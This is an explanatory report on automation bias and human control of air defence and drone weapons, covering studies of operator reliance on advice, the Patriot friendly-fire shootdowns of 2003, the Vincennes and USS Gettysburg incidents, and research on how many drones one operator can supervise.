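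People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which means relying on the advice too much. This overreliance levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence also affected how much people relied on the advice. If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make a new crew more prone to automation bias than no course.

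Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a suitable sample because fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification, and they saw no reason to expect such personnel to differ from other people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. The study ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were similar in age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, and they were less prone to bias.

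Kahn and colleagues had seen arguments for either result. Soldiers who expect fast, automated battles might hand over too much to a computer. But West Point teaches all cadets about working with AI, and the cadets have a strong incentive to learn because they may one day use such systems in combat. The researchers think education probably explains the difference but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

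Other explanations are possible. Horowitz and Kahn had reported their results by June 2023, while the cadets took part in May 2025. Many people became familiar with chatbots and their mistakes in those two years, so a public sample tested in 2025 might also have been better calibrated. The comparison group came from nine countries, whereas the cadets were at one American institution. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit, and they may have been more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

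Even so, the result suggests that error rates from online samples may not apply to trained crews. Hancock raised the same concern after finding fewer effects among pilots than earlier work had found among undergraduates, and wondered how much of the field's knowledge reflects beginners' temporary difficulties. The analysis of 18 experiments, by contrast, found no sign that professionals differed from students, but it included so few professionals that it could easily have missed a difference.

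Experiments with students and online volunteers can show that a display misleads people, and they are useful for comparing displays before anyone builds a console. They are a poor way to estimate how often a crew will be misled, because training could lower that rate and months of routine work with a reliable system could raise it. A 12-minute survey of cadets gives a designer some evidence about the effect of training but none about the effect of long routine use.

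### How reliable must the advice be?

Advice that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having. A simple calculation, using invented numbers rather than experimental results, illustrates the break-even point.

Let *r* be the probability that the advice is right. Let a_c be the operator's accuracy when the advice is correct and a_w the accuracy when it is wrong. The operator's overall accuracy with advice is then

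r·a_c + (1 − r)·a_w

If a_0 is the accuracy without advice, the advice improves accuracy when

r > (a_0 − a_w) / (a_c − a_w)

The numerator is the accuracy the operator loses when the advice is wrong, and the denominator is the difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice. Suppose an operator identifies 80% of tracks correctly alone, 95% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. The threshold is then 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. An aid that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy from 80% to 89.5%, while one that is right 60% of the time would lower it to 73%.

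The threshold depends heavily on what operators do when the advice is wrong and on what they would have used instead.

| Situation | a_0 | a_c | a_w | Advice must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 73% of the time |
| Operators check less because the aid is usually right | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 80% |
| The alternative is a good status display | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 87% |
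| Operators can usually tell when the aid is wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 40% |

The second row is a concern because a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving an aid can therefore raise the threshold it has to meet. The improvement may still be worthwhile, because an aid that goes from 80% to 98% accuracy easily clears even the higher threshold, but the gain will be smaller than a designer would calculate by holding a_w fixed.

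The third row matters for a system like the Tactical Tomahawk, where the alternative to a ranking was a matrix that already excluded every unusable missile. Operators with that matrix may do much better than operators with no computer, so comparing a recommendation with the performance of unaided people is too easy a test.

The threshold also shifts if wrong advice is concentrated in hard cases, as it probably is. In experiments, researchers often place an aid's errors at random or at points they choose, so some fall on easy cases where the mistake is obvious. A real algorithm tends to fail on ambiguous tracks, where the operator may also be least able to notice the failure.

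If an aid is right about 80 of 100 tracks and its 20 errors fall at random, the operator in the starting example gets 76 of the 80 right and 8 of the 20, for a total of 84, compared with 80 alone. The result changes if the aid fails on the 20 hardest tracks. Alone, the operator would have got 10 of those right and 70 of the other 80. With the aid confidently wrong, the operator may get only 3 of the hard ones right. The operator still gets 76 of the easier tracks right, but the total is 79, slightly worse than working alone. The value of a_w has fallen from 0.40 to 0.15, and the threshold has risen to about 0.81.

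Two things could reduce this effect. Bad advice on hard tracks does less harm if the operator would have failed on most of them anyway. Correct advice also falls on easier tracks, so a_c may rise a little, although the operator needed less help with those. The only way to find the net effect is to test the aid on a realistic mix of cases, with the errors it actually makes.

The opposite can happen when the computer and the operator tend to make mistakes on different cases. A computer may always mislabel a friendly patrol whose transponder has failed, while a crew who know when the patrol is due back will recognise it easily. The fourth row of the table shows this situation, in which even a mediocre aid can improve the results. It supports Jordan's old argument that people and machines should complement each other, but only if the crew have the extra information in time and the display lets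 them use it.

The rule treats every mistake as equally bad, but shooting at an airliner is much worse than wasting a missile on a decoy. An aid could cut the number of mistakes from 20 to 16 and still be unacceptable if three of the 16 were shots at airliners, compared with one of the 20. A weapon's designer should work out a separate threshold for each serious kind of error, or weight each error by its severity before comparing the totals.

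### Getting operators to check

If an aid's reliability can't be improved, the remaining option is to raise a_w by helping operators notice when the aid is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested one way to do this in 2000, again with a simulated flight task. Cummings reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both omission and commission and performed better overall. The effect depended on what participants were accountable for. Automation bias fell when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

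For a missile crew, this suggests reviewing whether each decision was sound rather than how quickly the crew made it. A unit that investigates every missed attacker but never reviews needless launches would give its operators a reason to accept any recommendation to fire. The benefit may be smaller in practice than in the laboratory, because soldiers already expect an investigation if they shoot down the wrong aircraft, while students have little at stake until an experimenter tells them they must explain their decisions.

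Cummings also recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task when they share it. They may also pass responsibility to the computer, as if it were another member of the group. This is a reason not to add a second approver by default. Two people who each assume that the other person or the computer has checked the track may be less careful than one person who knows that nobody else will check it. But Cummings notes that researchers know less about shared responsibility when people work through a computer, so a designer should test a second approver before adding or removing one.

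Cummings cites one study in which training reduced automation bias and another that conflicts with it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested one form of training with 24 participants who managed faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but still not always enough. The equivalent for air defence crews would be exercises in which the console sometimes recommends a friendly aircraft as a target, without the instructor saying when.

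Asking operators to decide before they see the computer's answer helps them practise, but it is a less dependable protection against bad advice. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' research had already committed to an answer when the robot disagreed, and they still changed it most of the time. A first decision is probably more robust if the operator has also noted the evidence for it and can look at that evidence again.

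Another approach is to tell operators how reliable the aid is. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, the researcher Jamieson argued that automatic target detection doesn't have to be perfect if a human still pulls the trigger and understands its weaknesses. Jamieson wanted to find the best way to tell soldiers how reliable the detection is, and the team planned field trials with working equipment.

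It would help a soldier more to know when a gunsight tends to be wrong than to know its overall accuracy. If the sight often misidentifies people carrying tools as people carrying rifles, or performs badly in fog, the soldier can see the tools or the fog and judge when to doubt it. A soldier who knows only that the sight is right 90% of the time can't tell whether its current identification is among the 10% that are wrong.

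## Approval, veto and automatic firing in air defence

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to notice when the computer had misidentified an aircraft. Twice they didn't, and US missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Army had given these crews a firing mode that came from nuclear missile defence, along with training that discouraged them from questioning the computer. Requiring a person to decide does not reliably prevent such errors either. One US warship shot down an airliner and another shot down a friendly fighter, both after people on board had decided to fire.

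### A firing mode from nuclear defence

In semi-automatic (approval) mode, Patriot was only slightly more automated than Hawk, the system before it. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile. The automatic (veto) mode was a much larger increase in automation over Hawk.

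An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, the first operational US defence against ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once someone authorised the system to start, its computer ran most of the battle.

That was a reasonable design for nuclear war, as a simple calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, *M* the harm of letting a hostile object through, and *W* the harm of shooting at something harmless. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

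p > W / (W + M)

If a warhead that gets through does 1,000 times as much harm as a mistaken shot, the computer should fire when the probability that a target is hostile exceeds about 0.1%, which means firing at almost anything suspicious. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as letting an enemy missile hit the battery, the threshold is 50%. These numbers are invented, but Patriot's situation is usually closer to the second case, so it needed more certainty than Safeguard before firing. That certainty was also harder to get, because Patriot works at lower altitudes, where airliners and returning fighters share the sky with missiles.

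When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it initially advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Hawley had worked on studies that found the algorithms too brittle for use against conventional aircraft. The mode stayed in the software because it already existed and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched on the system's automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system. Hawley argued for caution in 1992 but persuaded nobody. The Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

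Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", his term for places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs. A designer could add some by letting the crew require approval for any track near a friendly return route, or for any track that only one radar has detected, while the computer keeps firing at the rest. Without such options, a crew worried about one kind of mistake has to give up automatic fire altogether or find a workaround.

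### The Tornado

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry and is the fullest official account of the Tornado's loss. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March 2003 and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, heading straight for them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the aircraft's transponder but got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed both airmen.

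The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado also met the criteria. The board thought they should have reflected the threat Iraq actually posed.

IFF should have corrected the mistake. The battery was sending encrypted Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without IFF. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted Mode 1 codes, but the battery didn't have them loaded. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although the codes would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

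The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on identifying false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

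According to the board, the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The figures may cover different parts of the engagement. Even a minute is short for a crew with no independent view of the airspace.

American and British officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The RAF board listed eight contributing factors, and the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. These findings are compatible, because the procedures the crew followed allowed them to shoot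 down a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

In the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves. Approval mode would probably not have saved the Tornado, because a crew who believed a missile was coming at them would have approved the shot.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to ready. This gave people some control over each launch, but they exercised it by changing a launcher's state rather than by approving a particular target.

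| Firing mode | Hostile track, launchers on standby | Hostile track, launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an order to make the launchers ready only prepares the battery to fire, but in automatic mode the same order fires a missile if a hostile track is already on the screen.

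On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what followed. A Patriot battery reported one of the aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and its command centre made the same mistake. Seconds later, a battery nearer the fighting also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading towards it. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports.

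According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare for an engagement. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, killing the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The accounts differ on what the batteries had detected. According to Central Command, operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had created a false track. The Patriot interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If the same interference had affected both radars, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, although it seemed so to the people involved.

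The accounts also differ on what the command centre ordered. The Post reports that it ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account of an order about readiness. The full Army inquiry is classified, so outsiders can't determine which version is correct.

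The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and that the board was judging with hindsight. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. A better console could have prevented the misunderstanding by warning that a ready launcher would fire at once, naming the track and asking for confirmation.

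### Why the crews trusted the computer

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and the board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

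Even a very rare error matters with so much traffic. There were about 60 Patriot batteries in the theatre. If every sortie had passed every battery once, there would have been nearly 2.5 million encounters, and an error that occurred once per million encounters would have caused two or three shootdowns. The true number of encounters is unknown, but a system with such a low error rate could look almost perfect in testing and still shoot down friendly aircraft in a war. The record looked much worse from the crew's side, because two of the US batteries' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft.

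Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how to make them vigilant at the right moment. Hawley, whose laboratory took on the question, thinks it unrealistic to expect such vigilance from people monitoring automation, and describes the minute of panic as the crew's scramble to regain situation awareness.

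Lack of vigilance is only part of the explanation, though. The crew that fired on the Tornado noticed the track and responded quickly, but they had no reason to doubt the symbol and no means to check it. A more alert crew with the same training might have fired sooner.

Hawley's 2007 review traces the problem to the designers, who paid little attention to which tasks they were leaving to operators or how to train people for them. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers didn't fully fix the fault, and information about it didn't reach the training courses. Crews went to war believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

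Training had also become narrower. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything in the air. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley compares such crews to the software they supervise because both are brittle in unfamiliar situations.

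### What the Army changed

Immediately after the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific permission for every engagement. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. In Hawley's view, the change effectively took Patriot out of the war. It fired no more missiles, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

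The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the military to repair Mode 4 IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and to create safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The Army tried some of these ideas in an operational test in 2006. New software addressed faults that had appeared in Iraq, and a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters gave more people a view of the battle. The Army was beginning to accept that two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. Yet simulated attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, remained common. Hawley had warned beforehand that the crews were completing their training events without reaching the required standard. So the test couldn't show whether the new arrangement was inadequate or the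 crews weren't ready to use it.

By 2017, crews were practising incidents like those of 2003 and learning how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the Army's most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. The old errors still appeared in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode the crew has selected.

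### The case for automatic fire

Hawley would keep the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive together, operators who insist on approving each shot may not keep up, and some missiles will get through. He calls this under-trust, the opposite of the crews' mistake in 2003. Safeguard's engagement logic is appropriate again in such an attack, because most tracks really are missiles and waiting is very dangerous.

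He sets demanding conditions for using it prudently. Crews must learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it, and they need long, hands-on training with difficult cases. Developers must also test the division of work early, but the Pentagon's usual process leaves most of the evaluation until the design is nearly finished.

One compromise is to use automatic fire against missiles and require approval against aircraft, but this depends on the computer telling them apart. In 2003 it labelled both friendly aircraft as missiles, so this rule would have allowed automatic fire on them. It would be safer to base the choice of mode partly on something that doesn't depend on the classification software, such as whether commanders have cleared friendly aircraft from that part of the sky. But clearing it could be impossible during a large attack, when fighters may be defending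 the same area.

The Defense Science Board expected future wars to require defence against missiles and aircraft at the same time, and concluded that operators would need more control over the system's major actions. Hawley's leverage points could reconcile this greater control with his case for automatic fire, if designers let the crew slow down one doubtful engagement without stopping the others.

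### Two ships where people decided to fire

Aegis, the US Navy's equivalent of Patriot, is a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Crews can use it manually or let it fire automatically at targets that meet rules they entered in advance. In the two best-documented mistakes aboard Aegis ships, people decided to fire.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, reconstructs how the crew came to believe the airliner was an Iranian military aircraft. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport, and gave a normal civilian reply to the ship's IFF query. Three minutes later, the IFF equipment displayed a code that Iranian military aircraft used. The code appeared beside the airliner's symbol, but the signal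 had come from somewhere else. The most likely explanation, which officials never confirmed, is that the equipment was still querying the area around the airport and had picked up a military aircraft there.

The crew also believed that the airliner was descending towards them, when it was climbing. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation found that the ship's data had been accurate and concluded that the stress of simultaneously fighting Iranian gunboats may have led crew members to distort them. Puscas instead blames an overcomplicated display.

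Hew draws on later research for a more specific explanation. Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474, but a nearby frigate was tracking it as 4131, and the combined system kept the frigate's number. The system then gave 4474 to a distant aircraft that was descending. When the captain asked what 4474 was doing, at least one crew member apparently typed in the number and received accurate data on the distant aircraft instead of the airliner.

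This explanation weakens the case for stress as the main cause, because a calm sailor who typed the old number would have got the same answer. Stress could still help explain why nobody noticed the number had changed. A designer can do more about the track numbers than about the stress, for instance by making the computer warn anyone who enters a number recently used for another track.

The identification failure on the cruiser USS Gettysburg was harder to see because it produced no response rather than a false code. In December 2024, the ship was protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Two F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the carrier when the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The crew of one aircraft ejected just before the missile hit. The other missile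 passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, several sailors told investigators that the ship's IFF had failed often during the deployment. Those on duty during the engagement knew from experience that it was unreliable, but they did not know that it wasn't working at the time.

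Other sources of information were also missing or misleading. Link 16, the data network through which friendly aircraft report their positions, had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times reports that it was down for about three hours that evening, and that people on the cruiser believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having problems. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

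The chance to intervene after launch didn't help much. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes after the first report.

The investigators judged that the captain was wrong to fire, given all the information available to him, but acknowledged that earlier decisions and events, some beyond his control, had constrained him. The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors didn't challenge mistakes firmly enough. It leaves out the equipment failures, which deserve equal attention because the Navy found the IFF software fault across its Aegis ships and has spent more than $55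 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

Training could still have made a difference. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's strikes. A crew that knew the flight schedule and the carrier's landing pattern might have recognised the aircraft without IFF. Human approval is most protective when the operator has evidence that doesn't depend on the failed equipment.

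### What silence means when IFF is broken

A silent transponder is strong evidence of an enemy only if the IFF equipment is working. Suppose that, among tracks with a certain speed and heading, there are 20 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, and that working IFF gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Out of 21 such tracks, the missile and an average of 0.2 friendly aircraft will be silent, so a crew can reasonably be 83% sure that a silent track is a missile.

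If the equipment has failed, all 21 tracks are silent, and the true probability is about 5%.

| What the crew believe about IFF | Probability that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|
| It is certainly working | 83% |
| There is a 10% chance that it has failed | 31% |
| It has certainly failed | 5% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a careful operator can approve a mistaken launch without panicking or being biased towards the computer. An operator who believes that IFF is working, and reasons correctly from the lack of a reply, will approve the launch in approval mode and let it proceed in veto mode. Leaving the firing decision to a human offers little protection if identification has already failed and nobody can tell.

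The middle row is more encouraging, because an operator who thinks there is even a modest chance of a fault should be much less certain and has a reason to look for other evidence. The console should therefore display the condition of the IFF equipment next to the IFF result. It could show when a known friendly aircraft last replied, and raise an alarm if aircraft that had been replying suddenly stop.

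Checks on the aircraft matter just as much. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. The check would catch a transponder that had failed on the ground, and the improved warning would catch one that failed later in the flight. Neither measure would have fixed the Gettysburg's problem, because the fault was on the ship.

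Hew argues more generally that commanders must be able to check that their sensors are working and that the crew is using them correctly. Bode and Watts (2021) similarly argue in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, that operators should understand how the system chooses targets, where it is weak and what is happening around them, and should be able to scrutinise its choices. The Gettysburg case suggests that understanding the system should include knowing its current condition, since sailors knew the general weaknesses of their IFF but also needed to know its condition that night.

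### Mistaken shootdowns in 2026

Several incidents in the war with Iran may eventually add to this evidence. On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American fighters during an Iranian attack (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six crew members survived. But people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti fighter had shot the jets down, which would make the error a pilot's rather than a missile battery's (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Abraham's overview of 7 December, *Iran war* (2026), still describes the incident as apparent friendly fire.

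On 4 December, another American aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the military attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" but has released only preliminary findings. Patriot was involved in a different kind of accident on 9 March, when an explosion damaged homes in Bahrain. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026), an independent assessment, attributes most of the damage to an interceptor that exploded at low altitude. That case concerns the missile's path after launch rather than the crew's identification of the target.

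## Workload, and shifting tasks between operator and computer during a mission

The Patriot crews of 2003 each supervised one battery, but armed forces would also like one person to supervise several drones or missiles at once. Each extra vehicle leaves the operator less time for the others, so the computer has to take over tasks that a designer might have preferred to leave to the operator.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes drone control as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft flying, the next one navigates, and the outermost manages the mission, including the sensors and weapons. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too. An operator who has to fly a drone by hand must therefore put flying first and has little attention left for deciding what to attack.

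In all the earlier simulator studies compared, the computer did the basic flying. With no other help, one operator handled at most one vehicle. The maximum rose to two when the computer also helped with either navigation or the mission, and to four or five when it helped with both. When the vehicles navigated entirely by themselves, one operator handled up to eight search munitions or 12 Tomahawks.

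These numbers are not fixed limits. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues had to estimate the levels of automation afterwards, and in most of the studies an expert observer judged whether performance was acceptable. The vehicles also differed in how much they required of the operator. A Tomahawk never has to return to base, so part of the difference between 12 missiles and five drones may come from the job rather than the automation.

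### Estimating how many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers who study ground robots use a simple estimate called fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can control effectively. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, apply it to drones:

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs, on average, to restore acceptable performance. If NT is 60 seconds and IT is 15 seconds, the operator can attend to four other vehicles while the first runs unattended, for a total of five.

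This assumes that each vehicle needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, vehicles wait. A vehicle may wait while the operator works out what to do with it, while the operator deals with another vehicle, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Interaction time already includes the first kind of waiting. If WT stands for the other two, the estimate becomes

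FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the result falls from five vehicles to 60 / 30 + 1 = 3.

In an experiment with four simulated drones, Mitchell and colleagues found that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, 63% in quieter sessions and 72% in busier ones, while queues caused 5% and 11%. Helping operators notice which drone needed them would therefore have reduced the delay more than making each interaction faster.

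Fan-out leaves out many factors, including the operator's need for spare time. Five vehicles that each need 15 seconds of interaction fill the entire 75-second cycle of neglect and interaction. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that interaction should take up no more than 70% of an operator's time. That would allow 52.5 seconds per cycle, enough for only three vehicles even without counting any waiting.

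The second formula is also partly circular, because waiting depends on the number of vehicles. A designer has to measure or simulate the waiting with five drones before using the formula to judge whether five are too many. Averages also hide the moments when several drones need help at once. The harm from a delay varies too, since a drone that is five minutes early can safely wait 15 seconds, while one that is due over its target now may miss its chance.

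For weapons, the most serious omission from the fan-out estimate is the quality of the decision. An operator who approves every recommendation in two seconds has a fan-out of 60 / 2 + 1 = 31. Careful checking lengthens the interaction time and lowers the estimate, so a designer who tries to maximise fan-out may discourage operators from checking. It would be better to decide first how long a sound decision takes and then calculate how many vehicles that allows.

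Cummings and her colleagues later tried to include performance, using a model that accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. For armed drones attacking air defences, the model predicted that performance would be best with two to four drones and get significantly worse beyond about five.

### Four drones and four kinds of help

Cummings and Mitchell describe the four-drone experiment in more detail in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The 12 participants included students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to targets that they had to strike within set periods. Participants armed and fired the weapons, rerouted drones around new threats, and responded to changes in their orders. Three participants used each version of the scheduling display.

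| Version and approximate level | Help with the schedule |
|---|---|
| Manual (1) | A text table of arrival times, deadlines and next actions |
| Passive (2) | The same information as a colour-coded timeline |
| Active (4) | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and a recommended way to relieve each one |
| Super-active (6) | The timeline, with the computer arming and firing weapons unless the operator vetoes it within up to 30 seconds |

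Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and one with 13. In the busier session, the events came in groups of two or three within a minute.

The display made no significant difference in the quieter session. Performance fell in the busier one, and the group with explicit recommendations did worst. Cummings and Mitchell write that this group scored significantly lower than all the others, but the fuller analysis by Mitchell and colleagues supports only the claim that it scored significantly lower than the veto-mode group (p = .032). Each group had only three people, so one weak participant could have had a large effect.

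The researchers' explanation is still plausible. Participants could ask headquarters to postpone a strike, and they knew that an early request was more likely to succeed. The simulator approved a request made *t* seconds before the deadline with probability 1 − e^(−t/450), which is about 12% at one minute, 49% at five minutes and 86% at 15. Participants didn't know this formula.

The active display highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead. Predictions for the next five minutes were fairly reliable and later ones much less so, but the highlighting looked the same for both. Under pressure, participants treated all the predictions as equally likely and kept requesting postponements for distant targets while drones that needed attention waited. The computer also evaluated each conflict separately, so accepting its advice could create another conflict later.

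The Tomahawk students had trouble when the computer's ranking was wrong. In this experiment, a recommendation could be correct for one drone and still be a poor use of the operator's time. Advice about the future is most likely to hurt performance when the operator is already busy, the forecast is uncertain and following the advice takes effort. The experiment can't separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the highlighting, because the active display added both together.

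The veto-mode group kept the drones waiting least, but it destroyed more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups. Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by chat message, and the operator then had to stop the attack. Across all four groups, participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter sessions. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias in the veto-mode group. But the manual group, whose members fired every weapon themselves, also made more of these mistakes than the passive and active groups. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so overload is at least as good an explanation.

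One overloaded participant concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing, and missed six targets. Two cases can't establish which strategy is better, but they suggest that a display should make it easy to set a drone aside safely.

A system's stated level of automation may not describe how operators use it. Mitchell and colleagues summarise earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues that suggest this. In the first, approval mode worked better than veto mode with up to four drones. In the second, there was no difference, apparently because participants in veto mode usually carried out the computer's proposal by hand before the countdown ended. Giving them less time to object increased their workload and worsened their performance.

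### Who decides when the work shifts

If help matters mainly in busy periods, the division of work could change during the mission. The system decides when to shift tasks in adaptive automation, while the operator decides in adaptable automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reviews both and lists the main ways to trigger a change.

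A critical event is the simplest trigger for shifting tasks. For example, an aircraft could switch on all its defences when a missile threat appears. Crews can agree on such events before a mission, so the change shouldn't surprise them. But the shift happens whether or not the crew needs help, and planners have to anticipate the event.

The operator's performance is a more direct sign of trouble. The system might take over a task when the operator reacts more slowly or makes more errors. But collecting enough evidence of this can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, which is too long in many air defence engagements.

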